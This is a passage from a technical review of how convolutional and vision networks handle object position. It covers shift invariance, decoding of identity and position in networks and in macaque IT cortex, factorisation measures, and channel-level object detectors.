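The 5.5% for ResNet-50 is close to the 6.1% from five years earlier. The last column is about changes in the features instead of the class. Shifman and Weiss used the network's feature vector to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and checked whether the shift changed the match. This is a harsh test, because a tiny change in the features can change the result when two candidates are almost equally similar. Still, it shows that the features change with position in many cases where the class stays the same.

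### How much better designs help

Zhang's remedy, blurring before subsampling, had a fairly small effect in Azulay and Weiss's tests. With shrunken photographs on a black background, networks with blurring still changed their answers about 15% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a network with no subsampling (a stride of 1 throughout) was exactly invariant and about as accurate as one with subsampling, at roughly 80%. Recognition at that accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the position information that subsampling lets through. Such a network would need far more computation for large photographs.

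The borders matter about as much as subsampling. Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes and compared their answers for pairs of diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. An ordinary ResNet-18 gave the same answer for 86.4% of the pairs. Full convolution, which addresses the borders, raised this to 88.4%, and blurring, which addresses subsampling, raised it to 88.3%. Using both raised it to 90.0%, a gain slightly smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

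The alias-free network does best in the table above, but it is exactly invariant only when pixels that leave the picture on one side come back on the other. Real camera movement brings new pixels into view. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), which applied the idea to a small transformer, has much the same limitation. After a random wrap-around shift by whole pixels, the redesigned model's prediction stayed the same for 99.2% of images, compared with 83.7% for the original. Both models were about 70% accurate. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) added global average pooling to VGG networks but left their subsampling in place. The networks became much more stable, but their accuracy still rose and fell periodically with the shift, peaking whenever the shift matched the stride of the pooling, as the theory predicts.

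Shifman and Weiss made networks' predictions more stable under shifts without retraining. Their method scores every possible crop of a photograph by applying a fixed rule to its pixels, and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. Two photographs that differ by a one-pixel shift share nearly all their crops, so the same crop usually scores highest in both and the network receives identical input. For DINOv2, this lowered the rate of class changes under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.3%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The large ConvNeXt lost more accuracy, falling from 83.5% to 78.1%. The network itself is as sensitive to position as before, and the stability comes from the choice of crop. Behavioural tests alone can't show whether a system's stability comes from the network or from a step like this one.

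### Objects learned in one place

Small shifts leave an object in roughly the place where the network has learned to recognise it. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, moved objects across the whole picture:

1. They shrank each picture of a digit, a piece of clothing, a Japanese character or a rendered 3D object to 50 by 50 pixels and placed it at the middle of the left edge of a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels.
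2. They trained a network to classify the objects in that one place, until it got at least 95% right.
3. They tested it on the same objects at random places on the canvas.

The test used the same objects as training, so any loss of accuracy must come from the new positions. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

VGG16 and AlexNet performed at chance for every kind of object when they started from random weights. In most of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply even a short distance from the training position. Networks pretrained on ImageNet always did better, although ImageNet contains nothing like these small objects on black backgrounds. In a follow-up with 26 handwritten letters, VGG16 got 5% right across the canvas when it started from random weights (chance is 3.8%) and 84% when it was pretrained on ImageNet.

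Biscione and Bowers conclude that most convolutional networks are not invariant to position by design but can learn to be. VGG16 probably failed at new positions for the same reason the coordinate readouts did: objects at the left edge give its fully connected layers little useful training for distant cells. When Biscione and Bowers put global average pooling after VGG16's convolutions, the network got about 98% right at new positions without pretraining. So for this network, one design change could provide the invariance that training on ImageNet had supplied.

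ResNet-50 did not recognize objects reliably across positions, even though its standard design ends in global pooling. Its accuracy was high at some positions and low at others between them, forming a checkerboard across the canvas that researchers usually attribute to the stride. DenseNet-121, which also ends in global pooling, was the only design that did well on most kinds of object when trained from random weights. Biscione and Bowers suggest that this may be because each of its layers has access to the earlier layers and the input image, but they did not test this. Full convolution and blurring improved VGG16 only slightly, which is understandable because neither changes the fully connected layers.

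ImageNet training includes random crops, so the same objects appear at different positions. To test whether this helped the networks recognise objects that had moved, Biscione and Bowers trained networks on simple objects placed all over the canvas, then on different objects in one place. A VGG16 trained on letters in all positions and then on digits only at the left edge recognised 96.8% of the digits across the canvas.

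They also measured invariance in the features directly. Let T be the average similarity between the feature vectors of one object at two positions, and U the average similarity between those of two different objects at the same two positions, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Their measure is

I = (T − U) / (1 − U)

Subtracting U is necessary because some untrained networks produce almost the same vector for every input, which would otherwise look like perfect invariance. For example, if T = 0.9 and U = 0.4, I is 0.83. With random weights, I was almost always below 0.2. After the networks had learned one kind of object all over the canvas, I averaged 0.83 for kinds they had never seen. This is better evidence than any accuracy score that the networks represent identity independently of position, because calculating I does not involve the final classification layer.

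The invariance is also easy to damage. After networks had learned to recognize the 3D objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy, further training on the same objects in one place reduced their accuracy across the canvas to 79.6%. Biscione and Bowers attribute this drop to interference, in which new learning overwrites the weights set by earlier learning. A poor score after training in one place may therefore underestimate how invariant the network was before that training.

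The learned invariance also doesn't extend reliably to positions where no object appeared during training. A VGG16 trained with the upper-right quadrant always empty recognised some letters there perfectly and others poorly. Even training on very large datasets doesn't guarantee uniform performance across the image. *CIVET* (2025) placed single objects in the cells of a nine-by-nine grid and found that the accuracy of vision-language models, which are not purely convolutional, varied considerably from cell to cell.

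### When position predicts the class

Even if the training objects together cover the whole canvas, a network may not recognise an object outside the part where that object appeared. Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and trained a VGG16 on 18 letters, showing two in each area. The network recognised each letter only in its own area. In another experiment, they showed some letters everywhere and the rest only in the upper-right quadrant. The network never recognised the restricted letters outside that quadrant, even when Z was the only restricted letter and the other 25 had appeared all over the canvas.

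The network recognised digits everywhere after learning them at the left edge. The letter results probably differ because a letter's position helped identify it. All ten digits were in the same place, so position couldn't help tell them apart. With two letters in each of nine areas, however, knowing the area rules out 16 of the 18 letters, and a letter outside the upper-right quadrant was never a Z. Nothing in the training data penalises a network for using such clues.

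In Kayhan and van Gemert's test with red and green squares, from the section on theory, the height of the pair fully predicts the order of the colours during training. Performance with full convolution was equally good when the heights were reversed, and they took this as evidence that full convolution removes absolute position.

Lin and colleagues objected that the black background had decided the result. Black pixels have the value zero, so padding with zeros merely continues the background, and the network sees no border. They repeated the test on grey. With full convolution and zero padding, accuracy on the reversed arrangement fell from 89.2% on black to 4.8%, while accuracy on the original arrangement was 100%. The full results on grey are:

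| Padding | Ordinary, original heights | Ordinary, reversed heights | Full, original heights | Full, reversed heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% | 4.8% |
| Reflect | 100.0% | 20.0% | 100.0% | 17.2% |
| Replicate | 100.0% | 33.2% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Circular | 72.8% | 72.8% | 98.3% | 92.4% |

The objection is correct, but the table also supports part of the original claim. On a plain grey background, replicate padding blends in, as zeros do on black, and full convolution again works well. Ordinary convolution does not, even with the same padding. So the network stops relying on height when the filters cover all positions equally and the padding also blends in. Photographs seldom have plain edges, so their padding usually doesn't blend in.

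Lin and colleagues also moved both squares step by step from the top of the canvas to the bottom, keeping their order, and recorded whether the network's answer ever switched. In every design they tried, it switched on at least 18% of 228 paths, and they concluded that all these networks have access to absolute position. That conclusion is too strong for ordinary convolution with circular padding, where the answer switched on 34% of the paths on black and 26% on grey. That network has no border to detect, and its accuracy was the same for both arrangements. But it halves the resolution three times, so its features repeat exactly only for shifts by multiples of eight pixels. Smaller shifts can change the answer even if the network has no information about whether the squares are near the top or the bottom.

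In ordinary training, these shortcuts matter more when there is less data. With 50 photographs for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Kayhan and van Gemert obtained 31.1% accuracy with full convolution and 26.4% with ordinary convolution. With all the training photographs, the two performed about equally well, presumably because a larger collection contains more exceptions to any accidental link between class and place. Some links are real, such as sofas at the bottom of a picture and sky at the top, and Kayhan and van Gemert accept that a network should use those.

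### Moving the parts instead of the whole

A network could pass all of these tests without representing an object as a whole. If it only detects that fur, a wet nose and a floppy ear occur somewhere in the picture, it will recognise a dog in any position, but it will also recognise a dog whose parts have been rearranged.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which most of the three-by-three filters are replaced by one-by-one filters, so that each final cell depends on only a small patch of the image. The network computes a score for every class from each patch and averages the scores over all patches. No later layer can compare where the patches lie, so the network cannot use their arrangement to recognize an object. Kayhan and van Gemert tested the same BagNet in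 their experiment, where it failed to tell corners apart far from the border.

| Network | Patch size | Share of a 224-pixel image | Correct class among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| VGG-16 | no such limit | – | 90.1% |

BagNets match AlexNet, the network that made convolutional networks popular in 2012, using patches of 17 × 17 pixels. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, they score only 2.5 points below VGG-16. Such small patches can be enough because some contain strong cues to the class. For example, BagNets often identify the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers in the photographs hold up their catch. Moving the fish would then leave the predicted class unchanged, but the network would hardly be representing the fish.

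A classifier can work without using layout, but this doesn't prove that ordinary classifiers do. In one of several comparisons between the two, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture algorithm that roughly preserves which local features occur but not where. VGG-16 still had the correct class in its top five for 79.4% of the scrambled pictures, although people find many of them hard to recognise. The test is biased towards the network, because the algorithm matches the scrambled pictures to statistics of the network's own hidden layers. The method also fails for ResNet and DenseNet, so the result covers only VGG.

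Their masking test applies more widely. They masked separate patches of a photograph one at a time, added up the effects on the class score, and compared the sum with the effect of masking all the patches together. If a network merely adds up local evidence, the two results must agree. In VGG-16, the results agreed closely for patches larger than about 30 pixels. They agreed less well in deeper and more accurate networks, which suggests that those networks take some account of how distant parts are related.

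Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, removed the layout inside the network instead. Before each of the later convolutions, they shuffled the cells of every feature map at random. Each channel had its own random order, so even features from the same place no longer lined up. For comparison, they left the cells in place and shuffled the order of the channels. These are their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, with the last 30% of the convolutional layers shuffled:

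| Shuffling | Only in testing | In training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Cells | 23.5% | 74.1% |
| Channels | 1.0% | 67.6% |

An ordinary network falls to 23.5% when the cells are shuffled, so it uses the layout of its later feature maps, or at least is disrupted by losing it. A network trained without this layout does equally well, so the task doesn't require it. Fan and colleagues emphasise the second result and call spatial information "overrated".

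The 30% result is weaker than it looks, because in the standard VGG-16 a 32-by-32-pixel image has shrunk to two by two cells by the last three convolutions, leaving little layout to destroy. Shuffling the last 54% of the layers is a harder test, and the trained network still reached 71.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 57.1% at 77%, where shuffling begins on much finer maps. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, VGG-16 lost 1.4 points when the last 30% of its layers were shuffled. Fan and colleagues report losses within 7% across all their data sets, including full-size ImageNet, with about half the layers changed.

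In these datasets, then, identifying an object depends mainly on which local features are present, and their arrangement over larger distances adds a few points of accuracy. More information about layout may not be necessary to assign these labels. Hinton's argument for capsules concerned recognizing whose face is in a picture, where everyone has the same parts and only the exact spacing differs, and neither ImageNet nor CIFAR-100 involves that task. Locating objects does require layout. When Fan and colleagues shuffled the later layers of a network that draws boxes around objects, it placed the boxes less accurately but classified their contents as well as before.

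## Decoding identity and position together, in networks and in primate visual cortex

A classifier that gives an object the same label wherever it appears may still encode the object's position in its features. Researchers can test this by training one decoder to predict the object's category from those features and another to predict its coordinates. Neuroscientists do the same with recordings from the monkey brain, so the networks can be compared with the brain.

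### Locations from a single vector

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets*, looked for position information in the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The last convolutional layer produces 256 feature maps of 13 by 13 cells, or 43,264 numbers, which the first fully connected layer compresses into a vector of 4,096. Position can survive this step because the layer has a separate weight for every cell, but it might be lost because predicting the training labels does not obviously require it.

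They predicted each quantity with a weighted sum of the vector's numbers plus a constant. They chose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error on the training images plus a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a decoder with 4,096 weights can easily fit chance patterns in its training set.

For facial landmarks, such as points around the eyes and along the chin, the decoder was much more accurate than the same regression on raw pixels and came close to systems built for the task. Stride and pooling in the early layers made its predictions about 10 pixels less accurate. When Razavian and colleagues cropped the picture around the first predictions and ran each crop through the network again, the results beat all but one of the specialised systems. Points on 20 kinds of everyday object were harder to locate. The decoder placed 27.8% of them to within a tenth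 of the object's size, compared with 33.3% for a method that searched the last convolutional layer location by location.

They also decoded category and position together. A separate regression for each cell of a 30-by-30 grid and each of 21 labels (20 kinds of object, and background) predicted whether the label applied there. The regressions scored 20.7 on average, against 47.5 for the best system of the time. Their score was 44.0 for people and 40.0 for cats, but almost zero for chairs and bicycles. Some of the success may come from identity alone, because a decoder that recognises a cat and marks the region where cats usually are will be right about many pixels.

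Razavian and colleagues tested these decoders on new photographs, including new faces, but not on held-out positions. They also did not compare AlexNet with an untrained network. They describe the spatial information as "implicitly encoded" because the network was not trained to keep it, but neuroscientists would usually call it explicit because a linear readout recovers it.

### Position in the ventral stream

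In primates, visual information passes from area V1 at the back of the brain through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). In the textbook account, this route, called the *ventral stream*, processes what an object is, while a separate dorsal stream processes where it is. Damage to the temporal lobe impairs recognition, and damage to the parietal lobe impairs reaching and grasping. This division might suggest that the ventral stream recognises objects by gradually discarding their position.

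In 2016, Ha Hong, Daniel Yamins, Najib Majaj and James DiCarlo tested whether recognizing an object discards its position. They generated 5,760 images of 64 objects in eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces, with each object at a random position, size and pose against an unrelated photograph. They recorded from V4 and IT while macaques viewed the images, then trained linear decoders for category and for the other properties. The decoders for position, size and pose all did better in IT than in V4, the opposite of what we would expect for position if recognition discarded it. A convolutional network trained only on categories showed the same pattern, with every property decoded best from its top hidden layer.

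A later stage cannot contain more information about position than the image does, but it can hold that information in a more convenient form. The toy layer from the introduction shows how. Put the vertical bar, which is now the object, in column 2, and add a horizontal bar as background in the bottom row, across columns 4 to 6. The weighted sum of pixels that gave the right column on a blank image now gives

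2 + (4 + 5 + 6)/3 = 7

If the background bar moves one place to the left, the sum changes to 6, although the object has not moved. The vertical-bar channel is active only in column 2 before and after the change, so a weighted sum of its cells gives 2 both times. The filter has separated the object from its surroundings. Recognition also requires this separation, which is probably why training on categories can make position easier to decode.

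The random backgrounds therefore matter a lot, because a plain background leaves a later layer little to improve. However, Hong and colleagues split the data by image, so they tested on new images but not on new objects or a new range of positions.

*The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position ...* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) repeated the position decoding with eight objects and compared IT with several networks trained on object recognition. The table shows the correlation between decoded and true coordinates on images left out of the decoder's training. ViT-L/32 is a transformer whose only convolutional layer is the step that cuts the image into patches.

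| Features | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| IT, 2016 experiment | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| IT, 2026 experiment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The higher scores for the two convolutional networks don't mean that they represent position better than the monkey does. The decoder for IT used somewhat more than 150 noisy recording sites, and its score rose as sites were added before levelling off near these values. A network layer provides thousands of noise-free features.

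The improvement from V4 to IT also appears with a much simpler readout. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* analysed recordings from both areas with Hebbian readouts, which are computed just by adding up the responses to one group of images and subtracting the responses to another. A typical task was separating chairs on the left of the screen from chairs on the right. The error on new images fell from V4 to IT. Each task used only one category, so the results do not show whether a readout learned on chairs would also work for boats.

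### Retinal position and perceived position

Inferior temporal (IT) cortex might carry information about position merely because its inputs do. In all of these experiments, an object's position in the image was also where an observer would see it. Yakubovskaya and colleagues separated the two with an illusion called the motion aftereffect. After watching a pattern drift to the right, people see a stationary object slightly too far to the left.

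Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, then for 3 more seconds between trials. In each trial, they saw an object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. Their clicks shifted on average 0.20 degrees of visual angle to the left after rightward drift and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward drift. Vertical positions did not change reliably. In monkeys, decoders were trained on IT activity recorded before the drifting stripes. The positions they decoded afterwards shifted in the same directions as the human clicks, even though the test images were identical.

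So the position code in IT reflects where an observer perceives an object to be, not just where it falls on the retina. But the evidence only matches monkey neurons to human reports. Nobody altered the neurons to see whether the monkey's judgement of position would change.

The networks showed no shift. A feedforward network cannot show one because it retains nothing from earlier images, so the same picture always produces the same features. The recurrent and video networks carry information forward in time and could in principle have shown one. When Yakubovskaya and colleagues applied a transformation estimated from IT to the networks' features, the decoded positions did shift. The networks therefore encode position in a form that can support the illusion, but they lack the adaptation that produces it.

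### Training on position instead of category

If training a network on categories also teaches it position, the reverse may also be true. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this with images from a 3D graphics program. Each image showed one of 548 object models, from 117 categories, in a random position and pose against a random background. They trained different ResNets on the same images to estimate the object's horizontal and vertical position, its distance, its rotation, its category, or combinations of these.

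Brain-Score, a public platform, measures how well a network's features predict the responses of recorded neurons to new images, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over V1, V2, V4 and IT, a ResNet-50 trained on the 117 categories scored 0.412, and one trained on ImageNet photographs scored 0.430. A network trained only to estimate the distance to the object scored 0.399. Training on all the targets together gave 0.411, so the additional targets hardly helped.

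A network trained only to estimate distance matches IT almost as well as one trained to categorise objects, so a good match is weak evidence that IT exists to recognise objects. But the result is less clear for IT than for the average. On five further IT benchmarks, the networks trained on spatial targets did significantly worse than the category-trained ones on two and better on one. They also predicted primates' behaviour less well, although that behaviour was categorisation, which favours networks trained for it.

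Xie and colleagues then decoded properties that a network had not been trained to output. They compared networks whose training images varied in such a property with networks whose images varied little in it. In the middle layers, the variation usually improved the representation of the property, although one might expect it to make networks less sensitive to that property. Networks trained on position, distance or rotation represented categories better when their training images included many categories, and networks trained on distance or rotation represented position better when the images showed objects in many places.

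In the networks trained to recognise object categories, varied positions made position easier to decode from the middle layers but harder to decode from the last two, the global average pooling layer and the output layer. A decoder applied only to the end of the network would have missed the improvement in the middle layers.

These decoding scores are averages over five cross-validation runs, in which each decoder is tested on images left out of its training. Because the runs hold out images but not any region of the frame, the scores cannot distinguish a coordinate for position from a well-learned lookup table of locations.

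### Whether identity and position have separate directions

Two properties can both be readable from a layer and still interfere with each other. Think of a layer's activity as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Moving an object shifts the point in some directions and replacing the object shifts it in others. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, call two properties *factorised* if these directions are at right angles. Their main measure, for position say, works as follows:

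1. Vary the position while everything else stays the same, and measure the variance of the responses, summed over all units. Call it V.
2. Average the responses over position, so that the remaining differences come from other properties. Find the main directions of these differences, keeping enough of them to cover 90% of the variance.
3. Measure how much of V lies along those directions. Call it S.

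Then

factorisation = 1 − S/V

They also measure invariance, which is 1 − V/T, where T is the total variance from all properties. A layer whose responses don't change with position has a position invariance of 1.

The table shows the activations of two units under three possible codes, for two objects (a cat and a cup) at three positions (left, middle and right).

| Code | Cat: left, middle, right | Cup: left, middle, right | Factorisation | Invariance |
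|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angles | (4, −5), (4, 0), (4, 5) | (−4, −5), (−4, 0), (−4, 5) | 1 | 0.49 |
| Slanted | (1, −4), (4, 0), (7, 4) | (−7, −4), (−4, 0), (−1, 4) | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Same direction | (−1, 0), (4, 0), (9, 0) | (−9, 0), (−4, 0), (1, 0) | 0 | 0.49 |

In every code, the average response across positions is (4, 0) for the cat and (−4, 0) for the cup, so identity always lies along unit 1. A step to the right moves the point by (0, 5), (3, 4) or (5, 0), depending on the code. Each step has length 5, so the invariance is the same in every code. In the slanted code, 3²/5² = 0.36 of the position variance lies along unit 1, so the factorisation is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. In general, when identity and position each vary along a straight line, the factorisation is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two lines.

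With the right-angled code, unit 1 gives the object and unit 2 gives the position. With the slanted code, unit 1 is 1 for a cat on the left and −1 for a cup on the right, so a little noise can confuse them. A linear decoder can correct for position by subtracting three quarters of unit 2 from unit 1, which gives 4 for every cat and −4 for every cup. But the subtraction also adds noise from unit 2. If the two units have independent noise of equal size, the noise variance rises by a factor of 25/16, so the squared signal-to-noise ratio falls to 0.64 of its former value, which equals the factorisation. With the last code, no threshold separates the objects, because one cat is at −1 and one cup is at 1.

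Linear decoding can work without full factorisation, but factorisation makes it more reliable. Lindsey and Issa found the same in a simulation with ten properties, and the advantage was clearest when the decoder had few training examples.

Factorisation scores can be high by chance in large populations. Two random directions among 128 units share 1/128 of their variance on average, which would give a factorisation of 0.99. Lindsey and Issa therefore compared their results with a control in which they shuffled the object labels. In recordings from 128 sites each in V4 and IT, factorisation exceeded this control in both areas and rose from V4 to IT, as did invariance.

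They also rotated the average response to each object so that the differences between objects lined up with the largest variation within objects. This is like turning the first code in the table into the last. The rotation left invariance unchanged but made decoding of the 64 objects much worse. Identity in IT is thus easy to decode partly because other variation lies along different directions from the differences between objects. But position changed together with pose and background in these recordings, so the result does not isolate the effect of position.

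In networks, the experiments could change one property of a scene at a time: the background, the lighting, the camera's view, or the object's "pose", which here included its position and size as well as its rotation. They used ten altered versions of each of 100 scenes for each property. Trained networks were more factorised than an untrained ResNet-50 for all four properties. Training usually increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced invariance to pose and camera view. Position-related changes made up a larger share of the networks' activity after training, even though the networks had not been taught to output position.

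Networks with higher factorisation also tended to predict neural responses and behaviour better, but this is a correlation across existing models. The measure uses no decoder and does not depend on how positions are arranged within their own directions. If left, middle and right were at 5, −5 and 0 on unit 2 in the first code, its factorisation would still be 1, although no weighted sum would put the positions in order. A network can therefore score high without having a value code.

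Srinath, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli*, studied the position of an object more directly. As an object such as a banana moves, the activity of a neural population traces a path that is often close to a straight line, and a linear decoder reads the position by projecting the activity onto that line. They found that changing the background in natural-looking scenes moved V4 activity in directions nearly at right angles to that line. Decoders trained with one background did only marginally worse with others, and their performance fell further as the backgrounds became more different. Testing on new backgrounds is stricter than testing on randomly held-out images, though it does not show whether the decoders work for new objects or positions.

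When identity and position have separate directions and the responses to two objects add up, you can't tell from the sum which object is where. With the right-angled code, a cat on the left and a cup on the right give (4, −5) + (−4, 5) = (0, 0). If the objects swap places, the sum is (−4, −5) + (4, 5), which is also (0, 0). A feature map with separate channels for cats and cups avoids this, because each channel has its own active cell. Hong and colleagues, Xie and colleagues and Yakubovskaya and colleagues all used images with a single object, so their decoders never had to match identities to positions.

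### Features that a network does not use

A network's architecture may also let a decoder succeed before the network is trained. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how much of a decoder's success the architecture explains. Each of their images showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random place in the frame. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of the three properties, then froze the networks and trained linear decoders for all three. They trained the same decoders on networks with random weights.

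Decoding worked well in the untrained networks. A decoder recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. In another set of images, each showing a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, it identified each letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance.

Training made the property that the network had to classify easier to decode, unless decoding was already perfect. The other properties became harder to decode than in the untrained network with random weights, but could still be decoded above chance. Training had therefore partly removed them, although a comparison with chance alone would suggest that the network had learned them. The same can happen with position, as Lin and colleagues found for VGG-19.

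Hermann and Lampinen did not decode position. They checked their classifiers on images with unfamiliar values of the irrelevant properties, so a network trained on colour had to name the colour of shapes it had never seen. Positions were random in all the images, so none were new in the way the shapes were.

Training can make a property harder to decode even when that property predicts the label. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour could be decoded from AlexNet's features almost without error, but shape was harder to decode in some layers than before training. In general, training favoured whichever property was easier to decode from random weights. This may help explain why networks so readily use position as a shortcut when it predicts the class, as with the letters that Biscione and Bowers showed in only one part of the canvas.

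Another experiment used strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. One half of each string contained an easy property, which a single linear layer can compute. The other half contained a hard property, which depends on whether digits match and needs at least one more layer. The network relied on the easy property even when that property predicted the label 80% of the time and the hard one predicted it 90% of the time. Decoders could recover the easy property fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they recovered the hard one reliably only when the network was using it.

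How much a successful decoder proves depends on how hard the property is to compute from the input. The position of a single picture on a black canvas is easy to compute, because a weighted sum of pixels approximates it. The position of an object on a cluttered photograph is harder to compute, so decoding it from a late layer is better evidence that the network has computed a representation of it.

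### Unequal shares of the activity

A property's share of a layer's variance, which one might measure instead of decoder success, is a poor measure of how much the network uses that property. Suppose nine units hold an object's x coordinate, a tenth holds its category, and all ten have the same variance. Position accounts for 90% of the total, but a later layer can read both properties without error and may need them equally.

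Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found imbalances of this kind in trained networks. Their networks learned to output several properties, but the simpler properties and those learned earlier took up more of the representation. ("Position" in the title refers to an item's place in a sequence.) *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training a network on the hard property first narrows the gap, although the order of learning does not explain all of it. A hard, nonlinear property can also be represented in several ways that are not equivalent, whereas the natural ways of representing a linear one differ only by a linear transformation. Similar biases occur in larger models trained on more natural data.

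Xie and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks arrange the same set of images, and found that networks trained on categories were very similar to networks trained on spatial targets until the last few layers. But Hermann and Lampinen, using a different similarity measure, showed that a network trained on both an easy and a hard property looked much like one trained on the easy property alone. The similarity that Xie and colleagues found may likewise come mostly from simple features that every target requires, such as those that separate the object from the background. Xie and colleagues also suspect that current measures miss subtle differences.

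Factorisation can also miss interference between position and a property that accounts for little of the variance, because its 90% cut-off can exclude that property. Lindsey and Issa repeated their analysis with a version that compares the full patterns of variance without a cut-off, and their main results held. That version still gives the most weight to the properties with the most variance, so it could also miss interference between position and identity if identity accounts for little of the variance.

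## Single channels and heatmaps as evidence of objects and their locations

The decoders in the previous section combine hundreds or thousands of features. A simpler possibility is that a single channel responds to one kind of object and its active cells show where that object is, as with the vertical-bar channel in the toy layer. Reading such a place code would not require training a probe, and the code should also work at new positions because a filter has the same weights everywhere.

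### Channels that people can name

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) looked for such channels in an AlexNet trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training labels named the scenes, not the objects in them. For each channel, the researchers took the 60 images with the strongest responses and cut out the regions that caused them. Paid workers wrote down what the regions had in common and marked any that didn't fit. The share that fit is the channel's *precision*, and about 60% of the channels in each layer had a precision above 75%.

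In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 channels detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people, and six to different types of lamp. The number of channels that detected an object correlated more strongly with how well the object distinguished one scene from another (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). The network apparently learned to detect objects because they helped it recognise scenes.

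However, the 60 strongest responses reveal little about a channel's weaker responses, or about how many lamps it misses.

### The overlap score

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' descriptions with a calculation. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. People had labelled the objects, parts and materials, and a program added the colours. Bau and colleagues then scored each channel as follows:

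1. Collect the channel's values from every cell in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image by interpolation, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. The counts run over the whole collection.
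4. Call the channel a detector for its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

A perfect match would score 1, so 0.04 is a low threshold. If the marked pixels and the pixels labelled "bus" cover equal areas, a channel reaches it when just under 8% of the marked area lies on buses. But if each area is 0.5% of the total and the two are unrelated, the expected score is only 0.0025, a sixteenth of the threshold. Small objects also limit the score. If buses cover a fifth as much area as the marked pixels, the score can't exceed 0.2, even if the channel marks every bus completely.

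*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared these automatic labels with human judgement on the scene-trained AlexNet. The researchers kept only the channels for which a second group of raters had accepted the human description, which may be why the last layer has 114 object channels here instead of 141. The last column shows how often raters also accepted the automatic label for an object channel.

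| Layer | Channels | With an accepted description | Described as an object | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 2 | 0% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 22 | 59% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 109 | 57% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 127 | 65% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 114 | 75% |

Channels that detect whole objects also appear late in a deeper network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene, this time marking the top 1% of values. The 512 channels of its last convolutional layer matched 51 different kinds of object, compared with 28 two layers earlier. One channel, with an overlap score of 0.09, detected aeroplanes, although the training labels included only places such as runways and hangars.

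These matches depend on looking at channels one at a time. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by replacing each channel of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a weighted sum of all 256, with the weights set by a random rotation. The rotation is the same in every cell and can be undone, so the layer loses no information about what is present or where. But single channels detected 80% fewer distinct concepts after the rotation, so training had aligned many concepts with single channels. Classification accuracy barely depends on this alignment. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A layer can contain full information about an object even if none of its channels detects that object.

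### How a channel can pass one test and fail another

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argued that such channels should not be called object detectors. They ran 721,536 correctly classified ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and compared several measures of selectivity. One unit in the first fully connected layer appeared to detect Monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed them. But those 59 were less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the collection, 72 of which did not activate the unit at all.

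A lower threshold catches more butterflies but also more of everything else. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises *informedness*, which is

(share of Monarchs above the threshold) + (share of other images below it) − 1

The best unit in the network, also for Monarchs, scored 0.91 out of a possible 1. Yet they report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not Monarchs. (Their image counts imply a maximum of about 98%.)

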